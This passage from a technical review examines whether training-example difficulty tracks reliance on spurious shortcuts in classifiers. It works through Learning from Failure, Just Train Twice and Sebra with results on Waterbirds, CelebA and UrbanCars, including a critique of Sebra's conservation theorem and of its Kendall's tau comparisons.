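| Half-hidden landbird, open lake | 0.4 | 1.6 | −0.80 |

The duck with only a strip of pond has half the shortcut strength of the duck on the lake, but the network learns it slightly faster because the bird is easier to see. The blurred duck is harder to learn than one of the bias-conflicting landbirds, even though it is bias-aligned. Within a group, the theory predicts that the order depends on both core and shortcut strength. This order would match spuriosity only if core strength varied little or rose and fell with shortcut strength. The mechanism therefore supports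 claim (a), that networks fit bias-aligned examples sooner on average, but does not establish claim (d), that sorting by hardness sorts by spuriosity.

Fazla and Hashemi conclude that the shortcut dominates every score that rises with the loss, including EL2N and cumulative loss, so they propose a score with separate parts for shortcut and core difficulty. Their theorem supports that conclusion only for the initial period of training, and their extension shows that core strength affects the loss from the first step.

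None of these models describes how a network memorises individual images. Fazla and Hashemi's simplified kernel gives the same output for any two examples with the same features, and LaBonte and Muthukumar never show the network an example twice. These models therefore don't cover the late stage of ordinary training, when a network can fit even the bias-conflicting images, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did on Waterbirds.

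## Using errors and high loss to find bias-conflicting examples

If a network learns the shortcut before the core feature, its early mistakes should fall mostly on bias-conflicting examples. Many methods for training robust classifiers without group labels use this idea. They train a detector, a model meant to rely on the shortcut, and then train a final model with more weight on the examples the detector got wrong.

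*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) derives how many of the errors should be bias-conflicting under a simple assumption. Suppose there are two classes and the detector's prediction follows the shortcut except in a share ε of cases. It then misclassifies bias-aligned examples with probability ε and bias-conflicting ones with probability 1 − ε. If a share r of the data is bias-conflicting, their share among the errors is

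r(1 − ε) / [r(1 − ε) + (1 − r)ε].

With r = 5%, bias-conflicting examples make up 84% of the errors for ε = 1% but only 50% for ε = 5%. With r = 0.5% and ε = 5%, they make up 9%. Bias-conflicting examples are a larger share of the errors than of the dataset whenever ε is below one half, but most of the errors can still be bias-aligned.

### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) first compared the loss curves of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. When the shortcut was easier to learn than the target, the loss on bias-aligned examples soon fell to nearly zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting ones rose before falling. When the shortcut was harder to learn, the two curves were almost indistinguishable, so loss would not identify the bias-conflicting examples.

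Their method trains a biased and a debiased network at the same time. The biased network, which acts as the detector, uses the generalized cross-entropy loss,

GCE(p) = (1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability given to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss −ln p. The gradient of GCE is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, which reduces the influence of examples that the network gets wrong. Nam and colleagues used q = 0.7, for which the factor is 0.96 at p = 0.95 and 0.12 at p = 0.05.

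This keeps the network from correcting its bias. When a shortcut holds for 95% of examples, the gradients from bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples cancel under the ordinary loss once the network gives the shortcut's class a probability of 0.95. With GCE, the bias-aligned examples still contribute a gradient of 0.046 towards the shortcut at that point, and the bias-conflicting ones contribute only 0.006 against it, so the network's reliance on the shortcut keeps growing. The bias-conflicting examples also supply only 11% of the gradient towards the core feature, instead of half.

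The debiased network uses the ordinary loss, but multiplies each example's loss by a weight:

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D)

Here L_B and L_D are the example's losses under the biased and debiased networks, smoothed over training. Suppose the debiased network gives every correct label a probability of 0.6, which is a loss of 0.51. If the biased network gives the correct label of a landbird on water a probability of 0.05, its loss is 3.00 and the weight is 3.00 / 3.51 = 0.85. If it gives the correct label of a landbird on land a probability of 0.95, the weight is 0.05 / 0.56 = 0.09. If these weights held throughout Waterbirds, the 240 bias-conflicting images would have a third of the total weight instead of 5%. An example with the same loss under both networks gets a weight of 0.5, however hard it is.

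Nam and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. When 99% of the training images were bias-aligned, the method reached 74.0% accuracy on test images with random colours, compared with 50.3% for ERM. But when they trained the biased network with the ordinary loss instead of GCE, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than ERM. A network trained with the ordinary loss partly learned the digits as well as the colours, and it classified about half of the bias-conflicting images correctly. So high loss under such a network was not a good enough signal for this method, even though the colour shortcut was very easy to learn.

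### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a simpler procedure in *Just Train Twice*. They train the detector by ERM for a limited number of epochs, T, and collect every training example it misclassifies into an error set. They then train a new model on the full data, repeating each example in the error set λ times. The best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, and T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA.

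They compared the method with group DRO, which uses group labels to minimize loss on the worst group. One of their datasets, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and its shortcut features are mentions of demographic groups. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
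| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed much of the gap to group DRO but lowered average accuracy (from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA). However, Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two classes alone does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments, so the gain there may have little to do with finding examples that conflict with a shortcut.

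### What the error sets contained

Liu and colleagues checked the error sets against the group labels. They report precision and recall for only the worst group in each dataset, such as waterbirds on land or blond men.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
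| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

Precision on Waterbirds is low partly because the measure counts landbirds on water as mistakes, even though they are bias-conflicting. But the paper also reports how over-represented each group is in the error set, so readers can work out approximate counts.

| Waterbirds group | Training images | In the error set | Share of group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
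| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 88% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% |

About 118 of the 258 flagged images were bias-conflicting, a precision of 46%, compared with 5% for random selection. The rest were bias-aligned. Recall was 49%, so the method missed about half of the bias-conflicting images. The detector was wrong more often on waterbirds than on landbirds with the same kind of background cue, as one would expect if it also used the majority class as a shortcut.

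The effect is larger in CelebA, where by the same calculation roughly three quarters of the error set were blond women, who are bias-aligned but belong to the rare class. In MultiNLI, the error set contained about 30% of all training examples, and the worst group was only 2.2 times as common in it as in the full data.

### Better accuracy without accurate selection

These error sets improved worst-group accuracy considerably despite their flaws, so a gain in worst-group accuracy doesn't show that the selected examples were bias-conflicting. Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by using the true group labels to give extra weight to all bias-conflicting examples and no others. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for the error sets. In CelebA, nearly all the bias-conflicting faces are non-blond women, whom ERM already classifies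 well, so extra weight on them unsurprisingly helps little.

The bias-aligned images in the error set contributed to the gain. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the Waterbirds error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they replaced every image with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86.0%, so the particular images hardly mattered as long as each combination of class and background kept its share. Replacing images at random within the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting sets, without keeping the class shares, lowered accuracy much more. Part of the method's success therefore comes from correcting for unequal class sizes.

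*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector based on a fully trained network's sensitivity to perturbations. The detector flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as there were minority images, yet retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run. The paper argues that recall matters more than precision because giving extra weight to a correctly classified majority example does little harm. However, Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds error set had only 49% recall for bias-conflicting images, so high recall isn't always necessary either.

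### Stopping the detector and choosing its settings

A detector that trains for too long fits the bias-conflicting examples and stops flagging them. This happened with Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained network on Waterbirds. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that it happened often, even though worst-group accuracy on new data was below 10% in several cases.

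In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024), Jung, Song and colleagues studied how detection changes during training. Self-influence estimates how much an example's loss would rise if the network had trained without it. When they used fully trained networks and flagged as many examples as there were bias-conflicting ones, precision was mostly below 25%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the shortcut is a type of image corruption, precision fell as training continued. They improved precision by computing the score after five epochs of training with GCE and keeping only the examples selected in all three separate runs.

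The right stopping time varies. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) trained a detector on coloured digits for a single epoch, and its predictions closely matched the true colours. Jung and colleagues found one epoch too short for their method, but 3 to 11 worked about equally well. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues needed 40 to 60 epochs, partly because they used a low learning rate and strong regularization. Their penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for a network to memorize individual exceptions, was 10,000 times the one they chose for ERM.

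To choose these settings, Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels. When they chose them by average validation accuracy instead, the results were much worse:

| Method and dataset | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure, Waterbirds | 78.0% | 44.1% |
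| Learning from Failure, CelebA | 77.2% | 24.4% |

All four figures in the last column are below the ERM results in the earlier table, although Liu and colleagues had also tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy. The methods need no group labels for training, but somebody must still know what the shortcut is and label some examples. On Waterbirds, about 120 labelled images were enough, but using half as many lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%.

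Another choice is whether to update the error set while training the final model. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022) argue in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* that a classifier may learn different biases at different stages of training, so an error set from one undertrained model will miss some. They therefore alternate between finding and correcting biases. But Liu and colleagues found that replacing the error set every 10 epochs with the final model's own errors lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1%, while replacing it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. The final model's errors become less useful as it stops relying on the background. Frequent updates may still help where there are several shortcuts, which Waterbirds doesn't test.

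### Small models and easy-example filters in text

Researchers working on text developed similar methods at about the same time. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) used a small model as the detector instead of stopping a large one early. The detector was a version of TinyBERT with 4 million parameters, and the final model was BERT-base, with 110 million. Both language models are very small by current standards.

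They combined the models in a product of experts, which adds their raw scores for each class before converting the sums to probabilities. At this stage, they trained only the final model. With two classes, the loss gradient with respect to m has size 1 − σ(m + w), where m and w are the final and small models' scores for the correct label and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. If the final model is undecided (m = 0), this size is 0.05 when the small model is confidently right (w = 3), 0.5 when it is undecided (w = 0) and 0.95 when it is confidently wrong (w = −3).

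Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 MultiNLI training examples that the small model got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction for a sentence with a negation word, and in another 43% it had predicted that the second sentence followed from the first when the two shared many words. These are known shortcuts, so the most confident errors were mostly bias-conflicting. But the 1,000 examples were a tiny part of the 433,000-example dataset, and the small model was wrong on about a third of the validation set, so we can infer little from them about its errors in general.

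The final model improved on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share many words. On pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4%. On pairs where it does follow, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. The average rose by about 6 points, and much of the apparent gain came from predicting "follows" less often.

Other researchers discarded easy examples altogether, assuming that these contained the shortcuts. *Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) reviews this work and points out that training on filtered data doesn't necessarily improve generalization. Filters can leave subtle shortcuts in the data, where they are harder to find and study.

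Their own experiments also cast some doubt on hardness as a guide. They removed suspected bias-conflicting examples from the training data and tested a large language model on similar examples from the test data. Accuracy on the MultiNLI test examples fell from 59.9% to 51.7% when they selected examples by hardness (a low average probability for the correct label during training), and from 71.9% to 50.5% when they selected examples whose label was in the minority among similar examples. The hard test examples had lower accuracy from the start, but removing similar examples from training lowered it less. This suggests that many of the hard examples were difficult for reasons other than a misleading shortcut.

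### When most examples contain no strong cue

In nearly all the image benchmarks above, every example contains a strongly predictive shortcut feature. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that real datasets are different, and uses two measures to show it. The magnitude of a feature's bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from the overall label distribution to the label distribution among examples with that feature. The prevalence of bias is the share of examples that have a feature whose bias magnitude exceeds a threshold. Examples without such a feature are bias-neutral.

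In Waterbirds, the magnitude is about 0.96 for water and 0.43 for land, so with a threshold of 0.1 the prevalence is 100%. In CelebA it is about 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women, because being a man strongly predicts non-blond hair while being a woman only weakly predicts blond hair. All the women are therefore bias-neutral, and the prevalence is 42%. This fits the observation that non-blond women are not especially hard. Kuang and colleagues found even lower prevalence in two other real datasets, 8% in the photograph collection COCO and 15% in COMPAS, a set of risk scores for criminal defendants.

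Low prevalence is a problem for Learning from Failure. If most examples are bias-neutral, the biased network has to learn the core feature to classify them. Its loss on them is then low, so the weight formula gives them little weight in the debiased network's training, even though they are the best examples for learning the core feature without interference.

Kuang and colleagues created versions of Colored MNIST with different kinds of bias. They also tested a correction that cuts up each image and shuffles the pieces before passing it to the biased network, so that the network can't learn the digits' shapes. The table gives average accuracy on a balanced test set.

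| Training data | ERM | Learning from Failure | With shuffled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| High magnitude, high prevalence | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| High magnitude, low prevalence | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Low magnitude, low prevalence | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| No bias | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

Learning from Failure helped in the standard benchmark setting but lost more than 20 points in every other one. The correction removed nearly all of that loss but did not raise average accuracy above ERM when prevalence was low. It also requires knowing what kind of feature is core, since shuffling pieces is useful only if the task depends on shape.

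Jung and colleagues found the same weakness when they varied the share of bias-conflicting images in Corrupted CIFAR-10. Learning from Failure and ERM were about equal at 20%, but at 50% Learning from Failure reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for ERM. Using Learning from Failure without knowing how strong a dataset's bias is therefore risks making the model worse.

The evidence on Just Train Twice is more mixed. Kuang and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 73.1% on CelebA but lowered it from 76.4% to 73.0% on MultiNLI, where Liu and colleagues had found a gain.

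### Newer selection rules

Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, tried to keep the detector from memorizing bias-conflicting examples by training it only on generated images. They trained a diffusion model on the biased dataset, and the images it generated for each class mostly reproduced the typical shortcut. They then trained the detector on 1,000 of these images per class and applied it to the real training set.

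They also changed the selection rule so that an image counts as bias-conflicting only if the detector misclassifies it and its loss is more than three standard deviations above the mean. Group DRO then uses these guesses in place of group labels. At most a tenth of any set of numbers can lie that far above its mean, so the rule can find all the bias-conflicting examples only if they are rare. It could not find all of the 45% of CelebA faces that count as bias-conflicting under the usual definition.

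The stricter rule helped most when bias-conflicting examples were very rare. On BFFHQ, a face dataset in which age and gender follow the same pairing in 99.5% of training images, it raised accuracy on bias-conflicting test images to 74.7%, from 71.4% when all errors were used. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.8% with the stricter rule and 90.3% without it. Unlike Just Train Twice, the method did not use a validation set with group labels to decide when to stop training the detector.

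Ciranni and colleagues report that using the detector's errors to separate bias-aligned from bias-conflicting images was 89% accurate on Waterbirds and 96% accurate on BFFHQ. Labeling every image bias-aligned would be more accurate, at 95% on Waterbirds and 99.5% on BFFHQ. If the reported figures are ordinary accuracies over the training set, at most 31% of the flagged Waterbirds images and 11% of the flagged BFFHQ images were bias-conflicting. That would explain why a stricter rule was more useful on BFFHQ.

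Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, select pairs of training images from different classes that a pretrained network places unusually close together. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of the 986 pairs they selected shared a background or an accompanying object, compared with 18.1% of all cross-class pairs. Learning to separate such pairs raised accuracy on the worst group from 38.7% to 81.2%. The method needs class labels and embeddings, but it doesn't rely on a classifier getting the bias-conflicting examples wrong.

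## Ranking examples by the order in which they are learned

The detectors above sort training examples into two sets, suspected bias-conflicting examples and the rest. Moayeri and colleagues' spuriosity rankings are finer, but people have to inspect a network's features to produce them. Kappiyath and colleagues' method, Sebra (self-guided bias ranking), needs no such inspection. It trains a classifier and ranks the examples of each class by the order in which the classifier learns them, treating those learned first as the most spurious. It therefore depends on claim (d), that sorting by hardness sorts by spuriosity.

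### The assumption in a strong and a weak form

Spuriosity here is again "the fraction of spurious attributes" from the dataset that appear in an example. Kappiyath and colleagues illustrate it with a dataset in which most cows stand on grass in daylight and most camels stand in the desert at night. If we again count only attributes that agree with the label, a cow on grass by day has a spuriosity of 1, a cow on grass at night or in the desert by day has a spuriosity of ½, and a cow in the desert at night has a spuriosity of 0.

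The Hardness-Spuriosity Symmetry states that the harder an example is to learn, the lower its spuriosity, and vice versa. This form allows no exceptions, so a single image of a blurred cow on a sunny meadow would disprove it, because the image is hard to learn but has the highest possible spuriosity.

The paper's introduction describes a weaker, "local" link, which holds within a given step of training, but ordinary training departs from it over a whole run. Kappiyath and colleagues give two reasons for this departure. Highly spurious examples slow down the learning of less spurious ones, as Qiu and colleagues found, and examples with different losses receive updates of different sizes. In their conference slides, they present the departure as a problem of datasets with several shortcuts. Sebra changes the training procedure to remove both effects, so that the order of learning follows spuriosity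 again.

### The algorithm

Each epoch has three steps.

1. For every remaining example, compute the probability p that the network gives to the correct class, and set the example's weight to u = p^(1/β), where β is a constant.
2. Train the network on the weighted examples.
3. Drop every example whose p now exceeds a threshold, and record the epoch as its rank.

Dropped examples never return. Among examples dropped in the same epoch, those with larger weights come first. After a set number of epochs, the remaining examples go at the end of the list.

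The invented probabilities below show how this might go for four images of cows, with a threshold of 0.75.

| Cow | p after epoch 1 | p after epoch 2 | p after epoch 3 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On grass, by day | 0.90 | dropped | dropped | 1 |
| On grass, at night | 0.80 | dropped | dropped | 1 |
| In the desert, by day | 0.30 | 0.80 | dropped | 2 |
| In the desert, at night | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 3 |

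The network first learns to use the background, so the cows on grass drop out first. Lighting is the next easiest cue, and the cow in the desert by day drops out once the network has learned it. The network can identify the last cow only from the animal itself. The weights are larger for examples the network has already begun to learn. With β = 1.25, the two desert cows enter the second epoch with weights of 0.38 and 0.16.

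This weighting multiplies an example's ordinary gradient by p^(1/β), which gives exactly the gradient of the generalized cross-entropy loss with q = 1/β. Nam and colleagues had already used that loss to keep their biased network biased, and Sebra adds the step of dropping examples. Kappiyath and colleagues set β to 1.25 or 1.42 depending on the dataset, so q is 0.8 or 0.7, close to Nam and colleagues' value.

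The cow example leaves out that the background predicts the label perfectly in reverse once every animal on its usual background is removed. The same is true of a training set of only the bias-conflicting Waterbirds images. In UrbanCars, removing every car on its usual background would leave 400 of the 8,000 training images. The reversed background would predict the label correctly in all 400, and the object beside the car in only 380. A network could therefore learn the reversed background next instead of the object.

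The training curves suggest that the network trained with Sebra at least partly moved on from the background to the object. Kappiyath and colleagues took a validation set in which neither the background nor the object predicts the car type, and compared the network's answers ("urban" or "country") with the car, the background and the object. The network learned the background first under both ordinary training and Sebra. Under ordinary training, agreement with the object and agreement with the car then rose together, so the order of learning hardly separated the object, a shortcut, from the car, the core feature. Under Sebra, agreement with the background fell much further after its early peak, and agreement with the object and agreement with the car peaked at different times.

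### A theorem about weights

Sebra's objective minimises the weighted loss over the weights as well as over the network, and without some penalty the best choice would be to set every weight to zero. Kappiyath and colleagues therefore add the term β(u ln u − u). For an example with loss L, the weight then has to minimise

uL + β(u ln u − u).

The derivative with respect to u is L + β ln u, which is zero at u = exp(−L/β). Since L = −ln p, this equals p^(1/β), the weight that the algorithm uses.

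So far the derivation is sound. But the paper's central theorem, which it calls Hardness-Spuriosity Conservation, goes further. It states that with this choice of u the whole expression is a constant c for every value of the loss, as energy is in a closed physical system. Substituting u = exp(−L/β), and hence ln u = −L/β, gives

uL + β(−uL/β − u) = uL − uL − βu = −βu.

This is not constant, because u depends on the loss. With β = 1.25, its value is −1.20 for an example with p = 0.95 and −0.11 for one with p = 0.05. The error in the proof is that it integrates ln u = −L/β over u while holding L fixed, although L varies with u in that equation.

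Even a correct conservation law wouldn't have supported the assumption. Spuriosity in the theorem is the weight u, which the paper defines as a decreasing function of the loss. Harder examples therefore get a lower u by definition, whether or not the dataset contains shortcuts, and nothing in the theorem refers to backgrounds or objects. The theorem motivates a weighting rule, but whether hard images contain fewer shortcuts has to be tested on data.

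The published algorithm's rule for dropping examples also differs from the objective behind it. The rule drops only examples with p above an upper threshold, whereas the objective drops any example for which uL is below a constant λ. uL is small both when p is close to 1, because the loss L is nearly zero, and when p is close to 0, because the weight u is nearly zero. With β = 1.25 and λ chosen to give an upper threshold of 0.75, the objective would also discard every example with p below about 0.035. These are the examples the network gets most confidently wrong, and many of them are likely to be bias-conflicting, so the published rule is sensible even though it doesn't follow from the objective.

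### Agreement with annotated groups

Kappiyath and colleagues made one direct check of the assumption, by plotting training loss over time for examples with and without spurious correlations. The preprint includes this plot for UrbanCars only. The published version adds CelebA and BAR, a set of photographs of six actions, usually in their typical locations, such as climbing on a rock wall. The loss fell quickly for examples with spurious correlations and much more slowly for the others.

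This is evidence for claim (a), the difference in averages, which other work had already established for simple shortcuts. The plot doesn't measure how much the two groups overlap. The paper also doesn't explain how it divided the images in BAR, a dataset it describes elsewhere as having no bias annotations.

A stricter test compares whole rankings. Kendall's τ looks at every pair of examples and asks whether two rankings put them in the same order; it is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for a complete reversal. As a reference order, Kappiyath and colleagues used the annotations of two shortcuts, A and B, where A is the stronger:

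1. both shortcuts agree with the label
2. only A agrees
3. only B agrees
4. neither agrees

The experiments used UrbanCars and a version of CelebA in which the task is to recognise a smile and the shortcuts are gender and age. In both datasets, about 90% of the training images belong to the first group. For ordinary training, examples were ranked by the epoch in which their p first passed a fixed threshold.

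| Ranking | τ on UrbanCars | τ on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Order of learning in ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Human-supervised ranking | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sebra | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Kappiyath and colleagues also tested Sebra's components separately on UrbanCars. Dropping learned examples without weighting the rest raised τ from 0.12 to 0.79, and adding the weights raised it to 0.85. In another experiment, τ fell steadily as β rose from 1 to 5. Larger values of β bring all the weights closer to 1, so this fits the modest contribution of the weighting. They infer that the best β lies between 0 and 1, though the values they list as optimal are all above 1.

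### Reading the τ values

The reference order reflects spuriosity but also, to a small extent, hardness. By the paper's definition, an image with only the usual background and an image with only the usual object are equally spurious, since each contains one of two shortcuts. Ranking the first ahead of the second requires judging which shortcut is stronger. Both shortcuts in UrbanCars match the label equally often, so "stronger" can only mean that networks learn or use the background more readily.

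This barely affects the result. With the group shares of UrbanCars, only 2.5% of the pairs that the reference order ranks contain one image from each of the two middle groups, while about 95% pair an image that has both usual cues with one that has exactly one. Of all possible pairs, 82% come from within a single group, where the annotations give no order.

These ties matter for the size of τ. The paper used the variant called τ-b, which is

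τ_b = (C − D) / √[(n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)],

where C and D are the numbers of pairs in the same and in opposite order, n₀ is the number of all pairs, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. From this formula and the group shares one can work out what some simple rankings of the UrbanCars training set would score.

| Hypothetical ranking | τ_b |
|---|---|
| Images with both usual cues first, all others tied behind them | 0.99 |
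| Usual background first, unusual background second, object ignored | 0.72 |
| All four groups in perfect order, but no ties within a group | 0.43 |

The first row means that τ on this dataset mostly measures whether a ranking separates the fully aligned images from the rest. A score close to 1 would give almost no information about the order within the other groups, and no score could show whether images like the duck on a lake come before images like the strip of pond. So even Sebra's 0.85 tests only a coarse form of claim (d).

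Sebra's 0.85 on UrbanCars is more than it could have scored by detecting backgrounds perfectly and ignoring objects, according to the second row. On CelebA the group shares are nearly the same, and its 0.69 is slightly below the score of a perfect split by gender, so Sebra may have found little more than gender in those faces. An ordinary network doesn't find much more either, since its accuracy fell by 22.7 percentage points on faces with an unusual gender for their class and by only 2.0 on faces with an unusual age.

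The third row makes the comparison between methods doubtful. A ranking without ties can't exceed 0.43, so Sebra's score must come from its epoch numbers, in which many images tie. The human-supervised method produces a continuous score for each image. If Kappiyath and colleagues used those scores unchanged and computed τ over the full training set, then its 0.40 is close to the maximum, and the ranking is about as good as one of its kind can be, even though it scores only about half as high as Sebra's. The paper doesn't describe how it handled ties. It attributes the human-supervised method's lower score to the reviewers seeing only a few of a network's features, which on UrbanCars covered parts of the background such as stone buildings.

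Ordinary training does poorly whether or not its ranks contain ties. Without ties, a τ of 0.12 would mean that it put 56% of the ranked pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. With ties, the right pairs would outnumber the wrong ones by even less.

Because BAR lacks annotations, Kappiyath and colleagues compared rankings by their usefulness. For each ranking, they trained one model on the images ranked least spurious and another on the same number ranked most spurious, then measured how much better the first did on test images that break the usual pairing of action and place. The first model's advantage was 0.3 points for a random order, 4.6 for ordinary learning order, 28.9 for the human-supervised ranking and 32.3 for Sebra. The result for ordinary learning order is close to a test of claim (e), and it shows only a small advantage from choosing the images that the network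 learned last over those it learned first. Here, too, the human-supervised ranking comes much closer to Sebra than the τ values suggest.

### Training with the ranking

To train a less biased classifier, Sebra keeps the easy examples and uses contrastive learning, which adjusts the network's internal representations to move chosen pairs of images closer together and others apart. Two images of the same class and rank probably share a shortcut, so Sebra pushes them apart. It pulls an image towards others with a later rank, which probably lack its shortcut. The network learns to classify at the same time.

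For UrbanCars, Li and colleagues proposed measuring how far accuracy drops when the background, the object or both are unusual, compared with average accuracy weighted by each group's share of the training data. The table shows accuracies calculated from the drops that Kappiyath and colleagues reported.

| Method | Training shares | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
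| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | 85.6% | 78.8% | 34.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 95.8% | 87.7% | 82.5% | 55.7% |
| Sebra | 92.5% | 86.0% | 84.7% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice did better than ERM when the background was unusual but worse when the object was. Li and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole dilemma, because suppressing one shortcut strengthens another. Sebra largely avoided this problem and matched group DRO on the hardest images without using group labels for training. Its advantage is almost entirely on those images. When only the object was unusual, Sebra was slightly less accurate than ERM, and the paper reports a smaller drop for Sebra there because its accuracy was lower to begin with.

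Sebra also improved results on other datasets. It raised accuracy on the bias-conflicting test images of BAR from 68.0% to 75.4%, while the best competing method reached 69.9%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.3% on MultiNLI and from 36.0% to 65.3% on the smiling task in CelebA. On ImageNet, adding a watermark to every test image lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 26.6 points and Sebra's by 14.8, though Just Train Twice did nearly as well, at 15.7. On UrbanCars, the ranking took only 5 minutes on one graphics card and the contrastive stage took another 52, compared with 32 minutes for ordinary training.

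As with Just Train Twice, better accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the ranking was right. The claim that Sebra needs no human supervision also needs qualifying, because Kappiyath and colleagues chose the settings for UrbanCars and CelebA on a small validation set with bias annotations, much as Liu and colleagues did. On BAR they used no annotations at any stage and validated on a random fifth of the training data, so the BAR results are the better guide to how Sebra would perform on a dataset whose shortcuts are unknown.

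Kappiyath and colleagues state two limitations. Sebra is sensitive to label noise because, as they note on the project's website, mislabeled images are ranked late. It can also fail when the classes differ in size. If the network learns one class sooner, Sebra drops that class's examples sooner, the remaining data become more imbalanced, and the ranking may collapse. UrbanCars avoids this problem because it has 4,000 images in each class. Waterbirds might not, because a network that starts by predicting "landbird" for every image could lead Sebra to drop landbirds on both backgrounds first.

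### Why ordinary learning order does so badly

Anyone who uses hardness as a proxy for spuriosity has to explain the 0.12. Kappiyath and colleagues attribute it to interference. They argue that each step of training does favour the more spurious examples, but the easiest shortcut then disrupts the learning of everything else, so by the end of the run the order of learning no longer reflects spuriosity. Their ablation supports this. The version of Sebra without weights is the same as ordinary training until it drops its first examples. With equal thresholds, the whole difference between 0.12 and 0.79 must therefore arise after the learned examples start to be removed.

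One can accept the ablation and still doubt the conclusion. Sebra was built on the premise that hard examples have low spuriosity, but ranking examples by how late an ordinary network learned them gave a result close to random. The ranking that works comes from a different training procedure, which removes most of the dataset along the way, and from datasets whose shortcuts are easier to learn than the core feature. The local form of the assumption remains untested, although a simple test would be to compute, at each epoch, how well the loss on the remaining examples agrees with their annotated spuriosity.

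The accuracies on UrbanCars suggest another explanation that doesn't involve interference. An ordinary network classified 82% of test images correctly when only the background was unusual and 86% when only the object was, because the other cue still supported the right answer. Its accuracy collapsed only when both were unusual, as they are in 20 of the training images. The images with one unusual cue, which almost entirely determine τ, were therefore probably not very hard. Differences in the cars themselves could easily affect difficulty more than one unusual cue does. This would also reconcile the low τ with the loss plot, if the plot's examples without spurious correlations were those with neither usual cue.

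A feature that is learned early may also be a core feature rather than a shortcut. When Kappiyath and colleagues looked through the images Sebra ranked as highly spurious, they found a group of red, sporty-looking urban cars and reported a previously unknown bias. Colour may well be a bias, but the task in UrbanCars is to recognise the type of car body. Li and colleagues made up the urban class from types such as sedans and hatchbacks, so a sporty shape could be part of the core feature. Sebra ranks an image as spurious whenever the network learns it early, even if it does so because the car is easy to recognise.

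The interference explanation is plausible and the ablation supports it, but it gives little reason to trust ordinary hardness scores. Loss, EL2N and forgetting counts usually come from networks that train on all the data throughout, the same conditions that produced the 0.12. Sebra's 0.85 was obtained with its own procedure and doesn't apply to these scores.

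## How well difficulty scores match known groups, and what training on hard examples does

Most people who use hardness as a proxy take a standard difficulty score from ordinary training, the kind that did badly in Kappiyath and colleagues' comparison. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested such scores on ten datasets with known group labels. They checked whether the hard examples were bias-conflicting, which bears on claims (b) and (c), and whether training on them gave a less biased model, which tests claim (e).

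### The experiments

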